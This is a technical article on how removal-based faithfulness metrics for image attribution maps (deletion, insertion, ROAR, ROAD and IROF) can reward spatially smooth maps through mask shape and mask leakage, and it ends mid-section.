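# Why removal-based faithfulness metrics can favour spatially smooth attributions

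## Attribution maps, removal tests and spatial smoothness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell why a network gave a particular output by reading its parameters directly. An attribution map partly addresses this problem by scoring each pixel's importance to one prediction of one model. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, treat an attribution method as a function of the model, the image and the output class. The same photograph therefore has one map for "sheep" and another for "cow", and both can change when a different network makes the prediction.

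*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses such a map to explain a classification error. ResNet50, a standard image network, had identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" showed that the network recognised the white sheep but mistook the black one for a cow, possibly because its training data contained few black sheep.

A map is useful in this way only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used, whether or not the map looks sensible to people. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2021) describes a classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow rather than the wolf.

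Checking faithfulness is hard because there is no ground truth for importance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. Outlines of the object drawn by people are a poor substitute because they record what people find important, which may differ from what the model uses. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left is part of the evidence that it is a 3, since strokes there would make it an 8. When they inverted the highest-scoring pixels outside the stroke, the network's score for "3" fell fast, even though a comparison with an outline of the digit would have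 counted those pixels as errors.

### Grainy maps and smooth maps

Attribution methods produce maps with visibly different textures. The simplest method, the input gradient, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It tends to give a speckled map, with very high and very low scores side by side. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes this to differentiation amplifying high-frequency detail.

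Occlusion (2013) slides a rectangular patch across the image and records how far the class score drops at each position. Neighbouring pixels are covered by nearly the same set of patches, so they receive nearly the same score. RISE builds its map from smooth random masks, which it enlarges from a coarse grid, so the map is smooth too. Grad-CAM combines gradients and activations at the network's last convolutional layer into a small, coarse map. It then enlarges this map to the size of the image by linear interpolation, which produces broad, soft blobs.

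Occlusion and RISE are perturbation-based methods because they need only the model's outputs on altered inputs. The input gradient and Grad-CAM are gradient-based because they use derivatives. Grad-CAM maps are nonetheless among the smoothest of any method in common use, so a map's smoothness does not reliably indicate how it was computed.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Researchers had no correct map to compare against, so they tested maps by altering the input. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, destroying the top-ranked ones should damage the prediction quickly. In 2015, Bach and colleagues tried a version of this test called pixel flipping. They scaled each digit image so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1, computed a map for the digit's true class, and multiplied pixels by −1 in order of attribution, highest first. As they flipped more pixels,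 they tracked the network's score for the true class, averaged over 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The score fell sharply, but it fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose attribution was closest to zero.

Flipping works on these digits because almost every pixel is either black or white. For photographs, a test must replace removed pixels with some other fill value, such as zero, the mean, blur, noise or generated content. Bach and colleagues noted that a grey box may mask a flower well but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

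Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, carried the idea over to colour photographs in the same year. Their procedure goes to the location with the highest score, overwrites a 9×9 square there with uniformly random values, moves on to the next location, and stops after 100 squares, when it has replaced 15.7% of the image. They summarise the damage as the average drop in the class score $f$ over the $L$ steps, which for one image is

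$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares. A larger value means a better map.

One study compared three methods on three sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer without using gradients, came first on every set. Gradient maps came last, and on one set they did worse than a random ordering.

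Samek and colleagues also held that a good heatmap should be as sparse and non-random as possible, and they used the size of the compressed image file as a second measure of quality. On ImageNet photographs, this measure ranked the three methods in the same order as the perturbation test: relevance propagation first, with an average PNG file of 154 KB, then deconvolution at 164 KB and the gradient at 177 KB. An association between tidy maps and good removal scores was therefore on record in the first year of these tests. Samek and colleagues took it as a sign that the better method gives cleaner maps, but it could also mean that tidiness by itself improves the score. Their comparison cannot separate these two explanations, because the three methods differ in much more than texture.

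The versions most people now use are the deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. The deletion score of a map comes from the following steps:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the next batch of pixels, highest-ranked first, to the fill value.
3. Run the same classifier again and record the new probability.
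4. Repeat until nothing of the image is left, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good because the probability collapsed early. Insertion instead starts from an emptied image, restores the original pixels in rank order, and takes the area under the rising curve, so a high area is good.

Take a classifier that gives the class a probability of 0.9 on the intact image, then 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 after the removal of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. Between each pair of readings the area is a trapezoid of width 0.25:

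$$0.25\times\left(\frac{0.9+0.6}{2}+\frac{0.6+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0.0}{2}\right)=0.25\times1.45=0.3625.$$

A second map whose removal order gave 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0 would score 0.5375, which is worse than the first map's score. The average drop of Samek and colleagues ranks the two maps the same way, with 0.52 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

The value of a deletion score depends heavily on convention, so scores from different papers are seldom comparable. Gevaert and colleagues average the network's raw outputs instead of its probabilities, and they stop after removing 15% of the pixels to keep the image from drifting too far from the training data. Other studies have stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023).

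The fill value also matters, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different one for each test. For deletion they used a constant, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas has sharp edges and may look like a balloon. Both choices affect the result. Gevaert and colleagues point out that filling with the mean barely changes a pixel already close to the mean, that constant and random fills add high-frequency detail which can push the image outside the training distribution, and that blur may leave the information in place.

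The insertion and deletion tests are closely related when they share a single fill value and continue until the whole image is restored or removed. Gevaert and colleagues observe that inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ pixels gives the same picture as deleting the $d-k$ least important. Insertion therefore produces the same pictures as deleting pixels in order from least to most important.

In the first published comparison, on ResNet50 and ImageNet in 2018, RISE had the best scores, 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677, and a sliding occlusion window scored 0.142 and 0.662. LIME, which gives one score to each patch of similar pixels, scored 0.122 and 0.694. All four methods produce coarse maps, and the comparison included no plain gradient map, so it could not show whether the scores depend on how coarse a map is.

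Deletion and insertion are fixed-network tests, meaning they query the original model throughout. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in every training and test image with the mean and trains a new network on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map's score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the removed pixels from their neighbours so that the outline of the removed area is harder to recover. ROAD can skip retraining, which they estimate saves up to 99% of the computation.

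### How smoothness reaches the score

These tests use the values in an attribution map only to rank locations. Samek and colleagues define a heatmap, for evaluation, as an ordered set of locations. Rong and colleagues reduce it at each stage to a binary mask, with ones at the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a map by ten, or taking the logarithm of a map with only positive entries, leaves every score unchanged. Squaring a map that has negative entries changes the scores because it moves strongly negative pixels to the top of the order.

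The test therefore uses only a nested sequence of masks, starting with the top 10% of pixels, then the top 20%, which includes the first 10%, and so on. A map's smoothness can affect the result only through mask shape, meaning the spatial arrangement of the removed pixels, not their values. In a smooth map, high scores lie close together, so the top 10% of pixels tends to form a contiguous mask of one or a few solid regions. In a grainy map, the top 10% forms a scattered mask, with the same number of pixels spread across the image.

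The shape of a mask can itself carry information about the class, apart from the pixels it covers. Rong and colleagues imagine a task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a reasonable attribution map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, and a network trained on the altered images can classify them correctly from the hole's position.

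The usual measure of smoothness is total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values. For a mask $M$ with rows $i$ and columns $j$ it is

$$TV(M)=\sum_{i,j}\left|M_{i+1,j}-M_{i,j}\right|+\sum_{i,j}\left|M_{i,j+1}-M_{i,j}\right|.$$

Since the entries of a mask are only zeros and ones, this counts the places where a removed pixel touches a surviving one. These two masks each remove four pixels out of sixteen:

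```
scattered        block
0 1 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1          0 1 1 0
1 0 0 0          0 1 1 0
0 0 1 0          0 0 0 0
```

The scattered mask has a total variation of 12 because its four rows have 2, 1, 1 and 2 changes from left to right, and its four columns have 2, 1, 1 and 2 from top to bottom. The block has a total variation of 8, with 2 changes in each of the two middle rows and two middle columns.

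The gap is modest on a grid this small. On a 224×224 pixel image, a common input size, a solid 71×71 square covers about a tenth of the area and has a total variation of 284 if it doesn't touch the border. The same number of pixels drawn at random has an expected total variation of about 18,000, more than sixty times as much.

Total variation is a safer measure of smoothness when computed on the masks rather than on the map. Dividing every entry of a map by ten cuts the map's total variation to a tenth but leaves every mask unchanged. A nearly flat map with tiny random differences between pixels has very low total variation but still yields scattered masks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) study whether ROAR and ROAD favour spatially smooth attributions, and they therefore average the total variation of the masks over the training images.

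### When a metric favours smoothness

The claim that a metric favours smooth maps can mean several things. Song and colleagues provide the elements of a testable version. They take an existing attribution map and apply either a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, or a maximum filter, which replaces it with the largest value nearby. Both filters use only the map, not the model, the image or the name of the method that produced the map. Song and colleagues run the removal test on the map before and after filtering.

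A removal-based metric favours smoothness if smoothing attribution maps, without using the model or the image, systematically improves their scores. An improvement means a lower deletion score, lower accuracy under ROAR, or a higher insertion score. The improvement must recur across images, attribution methods and datasets, because blurring can improve a single map's score by chance.

By the data processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A filter that receives only the attribution map therefore cannot add information about how the model works. If filtering the map still raises its faithfulness score, the gain does not come from new information about the model.

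Several familiar observations fall outside this definition. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gives cleaner maps than the plain gradient, but it runs the model again on each copy, so a better score might reflect better evidence. Averaging a map within regions of similar colour also falls outside the definition, because it uses the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, on 1,000 ImageNet images, its own method did better on deletion when its maps were sharper and better on insertion when they were more spread out. Changing the sharpness meant recomputing the maps from the model, so this result does not meet the definition either, but it does give a reason to ask the question separately for each metric.

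*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides early evidence suggesting that ROAR can favour smooth maps. Its method, InputIBA, scored slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and another smooth method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Smoothness was the suspected reason, and blurring the InputIBA maps largely removed the difference. This result covers only one method on one dataset, so it doesn't show that the effect is systematic.

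Researchers can also check for a preference for smoothness by testing maps unrelated to the model. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared maps containing a single soft bump at a random position with random maps full of fine detail, and found no apparent bias in its faithfulness score. A second score, μFidelity, tended to favour the fine detail, so each metric needs to be tested separately.

Even if a removal metric were shown to prefer smooth maps, this would not show that smooth maps are less faithful, because faithfulness depends on how a map relates to the model, not on how the metric scores it. Suppose that a map consists of the true importance of each pixel plus an independent random error, and that true importance varies slowly across the image. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours divides the variance of the error by nine and barely changes the true importance. The blurred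 map then ranks the pixels more accurately, although blurring adds no information. The information was already in the map, but noise obscured it in the ranking, which is all the test uses. If the model instead relies on fine texture, the same blur spreads importance onto pixels that the model ignored. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) raises a similar concern about explanations that average over perturbed inputs, where smoothing improves visual clarity but may move the explanation away from the original model. A removal score could improve in either case, so the improvement alone would not show whether the blur had reduced noise or misplaced importance.

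## Why removing a region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels

Because smoothing an attribution map affects a removal test only through mask shape, a smooth map can gain from smoothness itself only if a contiguous mask does more damage than a scattered mask of the same size, even when both masks ignore the model. Photographs give a reason to expect this:

1. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each carries information about the pixels around it.
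2. If a single pixel is missing and its neighbours survive, they give a good estimate of it.
3. If a whole region is missing, the pixels inside it have no surviving neighbours, and estimates from the region's edge get worse with distance.
4. A contiguous mask therefore removes more information than a scattered mask with the same number of pixels.

*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) bases a removal metric on this redundancy. It argues that important features in images consist of many highly correlated pixels, so losing one pixel leaves the feature intact and should not change the output. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) also removes pixels in groups, because a single pixel shares so much information with its neighbours. Neither paper calculates how much more information is destroyed by removing a region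 than by removing scattered pixels, but a simple model can show the size of the effect.

### A row of nine missing pixels

The calculation needs two measures of what a mask removes. The conditional variance of a missing pixel is the variance left in its value once the surviving pixels are known. It equals the average squared error of the best possible estimate, so a value of zero means that the survivors determine the pixel exactly. Conditional entropy expresses the remaining uncertainty in bits, and it can treat a group of missing pixels jointly. For $m$ Gaussian pixels whose conditional covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, it is

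$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left((2\pi e)^m\det\Sigma\right).$$

The value of $h$ depends on the units of brightness, but the difference between two masks of equal size does not.

Consider a row of pixels that follows a first-order autoregressive Gaussian process, in which each pixel is a weakened copy of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$x_{i+1}=\rho x_i+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Every pixel then has variance 1, and two pixels $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. To estimate a missing pixel, only the nearest survivor on each side matters. If these lie $a$ steps to the left and $b$ steps to the right, the conditional variance is

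$$\frac{(1-\rho^{2a})(1-\rho^{2b})}{1-\rho^{2(a+b)}}.$$

For an isolated missing pixel, $a=b=1$ and the formula reduces to $(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$. With a neighbour correlation of $\rho=0.95$, the conditional variance is 0.051, so the two neighbours account for about 95% of the pixel's variance. Nine such pixels have a total conditional variance of 0.46.

In a block of nine, $a$ runs from 1 to 9 and $b=10-a$. The conditional variances rise from 0.092 at the edge through 0.162, 0.212 and 0.241 to 0.251 in the middle, then fall symmetrically. They total 1.66, 3.6 times the total for the isolated pixels. Even the block's edge pixels are harder to estimate than an isolated pixel, because each has a surviving neighbour on only one side.

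The determinant of $\Sigma$ is $\left((1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)\right)^9$ for the isolated pixels and $(1-\rho^2)^{10}/(1-\rho^{20})$ for the block. The extra information lost with the block is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{(1-\rho^2)(1+\rho^2)^9}{1-\rho^{20}}\approx 2.8\text{ bits}.$$

Treating the nine pixels separately and adding up their uncertainty would give a difference of 7.9 bits. This overstates the loss because the pixels in the block are correlated, so knowing one would help to estimate the rest.

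The effect depends on correlation, as the same calculation shows for other values of $\rho$:

| Neighbour correlation | Total variance, nine isolated | Total variance, block of nine | Extra bits lost with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 8.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 2.8 |

If pixels are independent, the shape of the mask doesn't affect how much information is destroyed. As the correlation approaches 1, the unexplained variance falls for both masks, but the difference in information destroyed approaches about 2.8 bits.

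A photograph differs from this row because it has two dimensions, which give a missing pixel more neighbours, and sharp edges, across which neighbours predict each other poorly. The row example also assumes that scattered missing pixels are isolated. When a random mask removes 10% of an image, most missing pixels still have all four direct neighbours, but when it removes 90%, about two thirds have lost all four. The advantage of scattering should therefore shrink at high removal rates, unless more distant pixels are also informative.

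### Random pixels against one random rectangle

Song and colleagues compared the two mask shapes on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. One mask removed pixels chosen uniformly at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither used the classifier or an attribution map. They ran ROAR with each mask on a ResNet50 network that had already learned from ImageNet, and it reached these accuracies after retraining:

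| Share of image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7556 | 0.6586 |
| 30% | 0.7269 | 0.4384 |
| 50% | 0.7099 | 0.2815 |
| 70% | 0.6772 | 0.1705 |
| 90% | 0.6195 | 0.0533 |

Removing a rectangle covering a tenth of the image lowered accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels at random. Increasing the share of pixels removed from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points with random pixels and by 61 points with the rectangle. ROAR would therefore score the rectangle far above the random pixels, although neither uses any information about the model.

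The result for 90% random removal also shows that useful redundancy extends well beyond directly neighbouring pixels. In a 224×224 image, the remaining 10% has about as many pixels as a 71×71 thumbnail, spread over the whole scene. Removing a rectangle that covers 90% of the image may leave only strips near the border, with little or none of the bird.

Retraining affects how to interpret the result, because the new network was trained on thousands of images with the same kind of damage and could learn to work around scattered holes. Without retraining, a network may react to the holes themselves. The rectangle's position is random, so it cannot reveal the species, whereas a hole that follows the outline of the bird might.

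The experiment doesn't separate the effect of redundancy between neighbouring pixels from the other effects of removing a rectangle. A rectangle can cover a bird's whole head, while random pixels almost always leave some of it visible. This distinction matters little for the fairness of a removal test, because a smooth map produces solid regions and benefits either way. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one dataset and one network. Song and colleagues caution that their findings come from images, where spatial structure is strong, and that the bias may take a different form in text or graphs.

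### When lost pixels are lost evidence for the class

The autoregressive example measures how much of the image a mask removes, whereas a removal test depends on how much the mask reduces the evidence for the class. Mutual information, written $I$, connects the two. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $R$ be the removed pixels, $S$ the surviving ones and $Y$ the class label. The evidence about the label that disappears with $R$ satisfies

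$$I(R,S;Y)-I(S;Y)=I(R;Y\mid S)\le H(R\mid S),$$

where $H(R\mid S)$ is the conditional entropy of the removed pixels, with each pixel taking one of a finite set of values. If the survivors determine the missing pixels exactly, nothing about the label is lost. Otherwise the conditional entropy sets only an upper limit on the loss. Removing a region raises this limit but does not force the loss to rise with it. With 200 equally common species, the label contains just 7.6 bits, so most of the information in a large removed region must concern something else.

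Removing a patch of sky next to a bird may not affect a classifier's output, while removing the same number of scattered pixels will remove some of the bird. Samek and colleagues observed in 2015 that background matters less for object categories, whereas cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. In their tests, the attribution maps also outperformed a random removal order by a smaller margin on the two sets of scene photographs than on ImageNet. The effect of removing a randomly placed region should therefore vary more for photographs of a single object than for cluttered scenes.

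When an image's fine texture identifies what it shows, removing scattered pixels can destroy more of that evidence than removing a solid region, even though the solid region removes more information about the pixels. Suppose that two fabrics have the same colours and differ only in how each pixel relates to the next, and that one of them fills the image. A random mask that removes half the pixels leaves a given pair of neighbours intact with probability 0.25, while removing a solid region of the same size leaves almost half of all pairs intact. At 90% removal, the figures are 1% and almost 10%. The difference is larger for bigger patterns. At 50% removal, a 3×3 pattern survives a random mask only once in 512 cases, but almost half of all such patterns survive outside a solid region.

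Whole parts of an object can also be redundant with each other. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that a trained model need not use every informative feature in its data. If a model identifies a bird by its head, a faithful map highlights the head, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network can then learn to use the wings. Masking a contiguous region therefore may not lower accuracy much, even when the mask covers exactly what the original model used.

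These cases rule out a general proof that removing a region does more damage than removing scattered pixels. The CUB-200 experiment is more informative than the calculation on this point because some of its random rectangles must have fallen on background, yet the rectangles still did far more damage on average. For photographs of birds, the extra pixel information lost with a region evidently includes a lot of information about the species. Extending this conclusion to fabrics, or to microscope images in which fine texture determines the class, would require a separate test.

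### Removing patches and segments

If mask shape distorts the comparison, an evaluator can reduce the problem by removing larger units, such as the non-overlapping 9×9 squares used by Samek and colleagues. The evaluator then removes solid blocks of 81 pixels even when the map is grainy, so a grainy map no longer scores worse than a smooth one just because each of its missing pixels is easy to estimate.

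The map still determines whether the removed squares lie apart or together. One hundred 9×9 squares contain 8,100 pixels and have a total variation of 3,600 if they are separate, or 360 if they form one solid 90×90 block. The same number of isolated single pixels would have a total variation of 32,400. Removing squares instead of single pixels therefore narrows the possible range of total variation from a factor of 90 to a factor of ten.

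The result is similar for the row of pixels, measured in bits. With a correlation of 0.95, replacing 81 isolated missing pixels with nine separate blocks of nine increases the information lost by 25 bits. Joining the nine blocks into one adds another 11. In this example, removing blocks instead of isolated pixels eliminates about 70% of the advantage that a fully contiguous mask has.

Rieger and Hansen's IROF, short for Iterative Removal of Features, adapts the units to the image:

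1. Divide the image into about 300 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour.
2. Average the absolute attribution scores within each segment and rank the segments by this average.
3. Replace the segments with the mean colour of the dataset, highest-ranked first, and record the class score after each replacement.
4. Divide the scores by the score for the intact image, take the area above the resulting curve, and average it over many images.

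A larger area means a better map. The averaging in the second step smooths every map before the test uses it, so blurring a map over distances much shorter than a segment should change its IROF score little. Such a blur mostly moves attribution within segments, though it can move some across their boundaries. A wide blur can change the ranking completely.

Rieger and Hansen judged their segment-based metric, IROF, by how clearly it separated attribution maps from random removal. For plain gradient maps on forty images, they removed the top-ranked 10% and used a paired t-test to compare the damage with that from random removal. With the mean as the fill value, the p-value was 0.0000036 for IROF, 0.0087 for the squares of Samek and colleagues, and 0.043 for single pixels. With black, it was 0.12 for IROF and 0.06 for single pixels, so the advantage of segments depended on the fill value.

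A low p-value also doesn't show what the test has detected. Rieger and Hansen included a Sobel edge detector, which marks edges in the image without using the classifier. On ResNet50, removing random segments scored 65.5, the Sobel map 75.6 and Grad-CAM, the best method, 78.5. The edge map thus covered more than three quarters of the distance from random to the best score. On a skin disease task, the Sobel map scored 30.3, ahead of the plain gradient at 25.7 and integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from an empty image, at 29.2. Evidently, a map can still score well under segment-wise removal because it follows the content of the image.

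Coarse maps do not all score well under IROF. Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad had the highest IROF score on each of the five ImageNet networks that Rieger and Hansen tested, which could reflect better explanations, some remaining advantage for smooth maps, or both. LIME maps are also coarse, but they scored below the plain gradient on four of the five networks. Rieger and Hansen put LIME's uneven results down to random sampling.

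The unit of removal has no standard size, and scores based on very different units are hard to compare. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) uses 4×4 blocks on CIFAR and 32×32 blocks on ImageNet, while Gevaert and colleagues run IROF with about 100 segments. In a 224×224 image, segments average about 500 pixels each if there are 100 of them and about 170 if there are 300. A 9×9 square contains 81 pixels, and a 32×32 block contains 1,024.

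Blücher and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by removing random segments from images and averaging the network's probability for the original class as more segments disappeared. They varied the number of segments from 10 to 500 and their shapes from rectangles to outlines of whole objects. The removal order was random, so no attribution method could influence the result. The typical spread in the average probability was 0.074 across numbers of segments and 0.037 across shapes. The fill value mattered more than either, with a spread of 0.188. The networks were not retrained, so these measurements may reflect reactions to unnatural images as well as lost information.

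Patch size also affects perturbation-based attribution maps. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) varied the patches used to explain a model that detects floods in radar images, keeping the type of fill the same. Relevance scores fell as the patches became smaller. This fits the redundancy argument, because the surroundings of a small patch reveal more of what it hides. But a smaller patch also hides fewer pixels, which would lower the scores even if the pixels were independent.

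In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) averaged gradient maps within groups of pixels, giving every pixel in a group the same score. They compared equal numbers of square patches, random sets of pixels, and superpixels, which are segments that follow the image content. On 200 ImageNet images, grouping the plain gradient into squares raised its insertion score from 54.2% to 58.0%, while random groups lowered it to 42.9%. Squares beat random groups on insertion for all four gradient methods tested, by 12 to 16 percentage points. Contiguity explains only part of this gap, because averaging over unrelated pixels also destroys most of the pattern in the original map.

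On deletion, however, where lower is better, squares worsened the plain gradient's score from 14.0% to 21.4%, and the other three methods' scores too. Removing solid squares was evidently less damaging to these unretrained networks than removing the individual pixels the gradient picked out. Superpixels scored 13.8% on deletion and 62.9% on insertion for the plain gradient, better than squares on both. Two groupings with the same number of solid patches can therefore score very differently, depending on how well the patches fit the image.

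Larger units also lose detail. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes this trade-off for occlusion maps, where a perturbation that is too large is no longer local, but a single pixel is too small to cover a pattern. Evaluation involves the same trade-off. Gevaert and colleagues note that a method which finds the few pixels with the greatest effect on the output may do very well on deletion and poorly on IROF, while a method that identifies the right regions may do the opposite. IROF uses only the average within each segment, so a map that picks out the decisive pixels gets the same score as one that spreads the same total evenly over the segment.

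## Retraining tests and the reward for blurred maps

A classifier can fail on an image with missing pixels because those pixels held the evidence it needed, or because it was trained only on intact images and the holes themselves disrupt it. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR in 2018 to remove the second cause. ROAR trains a new network on images with the same kind of holes, so any remaining fall in accuracy should reflect lost evidence. But the evidence lost depends on the shape of the mask as well as on the map's faithfulness, and the new network can also learn to use information in the mask itself.

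### How ROAR works

For one attribution method, ROAR takes the following steps:

1. Train a classifier on the intact training images.
2. Use it to compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction of pixels, called the drop rate, with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images and their original labels.
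5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at other drop rates, training several networks at each rate to average out chance differences.

Hooker and colleagues used drop rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and trained five networks at each, so testing one method on one dataset took 25 trainings. They justified this retraining mainly with a test that replaced random pixels. ResNet50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the images, and almost all of the original network's fall in accuracy came from its reaction to the alteration.

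They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve useless ones. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

Hooker and colleagues took this as a success for ROAR, but the example also shows a drawback. All 16 features share a noise term, which a linear model can estimate from the twelve "useless" features and subtract from the other four. The original model therefore used those twelve features, and its accuracy fell when they were removed. The retrained model did not need them because four features are enough to cancel the noise. ROAR correctly measured the evidence in the data, but faithfulness concerns what the original model used, and the test without retraining came closer to measuring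 that.

### The ranking of 2018

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) generally did worse than random pixels. SmoothGrad, here with 15 noisy copies of each image, did no better. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than everything else: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

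On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs on which the network reached 66.65% with intact images, retrained accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

| Map | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 60.1 | 51.1 | 38.1 |
| Sobel edges | 59.7 | 56.3 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 62.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.9 | 33.0 | 12.4 |
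| VarGrad | 41.7 | 33.2 | 9.2 |

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods "appear to remove whole objects", while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. They left the reason to future research. Squaring a single gradient map, without averaging, made it perform only slightly better than a random choice of pixels, so ignoring the sign of the gradient does not explain the gap between the winning methods and the others.

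Mask shape is an obvious candidate, and the two controls in this experiment could not rule it out. Random pixels give a scattered mask and a Sobel filter gives thin lines along edges, so neither control removes solid regions. A random rectangle would have been a more demanding control, because rectangles did much more damage than random pixels in the later CUB-200 experiment.

### Accuracy as a measure of label information

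Rong and colleagues made the logic of retraining explicit in 2022. Let $Y$ be the label and $X'$ the masked image. The label information left in the masked image, $I(X';Y)$, limits how accurate any classifier of masked images can be. For two equally common classes, the accuracy of the best possible classifier satisfies

$$\frac{1+I(X';Y)}{2}\le \text{accuracy}\le H_2^{-1}\left(1-I(X';Y)\right).$$

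Here $H_2(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, and $H_2^{-1}$ gives the probability between one half and one that has a given entropy. Both bounds are 50% when no information is left and 100% when one bit is left. This reading requires retraining, because the original network may be far from the best classifier of masked images.

The bounds put the best accuracy between 67% and 83% if a masked image carries 0.34 bits, and between 65% and 81% if it carries 0.30 bits. These ranges overlap, so slightly lower accuracy need not mean that less information remains, even with perfect training. Large differences, such as the one between SmoothGrad and VarGrad on Birdsnap, are much safer to interpret.

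$I(X';Y)$ contains no term for the original model, which affects it only by influencing which pixels are removed. A low value means that the mask removed the data's information about the label, and a mask can do this without identifying what the model used.

### Mask leakage

To separate the label information in the surviving pixels from any in the mask's shape, Rong and colleagues use an identity in which $M$ is the mask:

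$$I(X';Y)=I(X';Y\mid M)+I(M;Y)-I(M;Y\mid X').$$

The first term on the right is the information the image adds about the label once the mask is known, and this is what an evaluation should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the label on its own. The third corrects for any mask information that cannot be recovered from the masked image. If the fill value is a constant, a network can usually detect which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and all of the mask's information about the label counts towards accuracy.

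To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for full images. A second small network, trained to tell filled pixels from original ones, made almost no errors when the fill was constant.

Leakage keeps accuracy high whichever pixels the mask removes. This worsens a map's score when the most important pixels are removed first and improves it when the least important are removed first. The Birdsnap results fit this pattern. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels, accuracy was 64.6% for SmoothGrad, 57.5% for the gradient, 55.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 55.0% for VarGrad. Higher accuracy is better in this test, so the methods rank in the reverse of their order when the top-ranked 90% are removed.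 Redundancy between neighbouring pixels could also contribute, since a compact group of pixels carries less information about the whole image than the same number spread out.

### How ROAD fills the holes

ROAD reduces leakage by making the filled pixels hard to recognise. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

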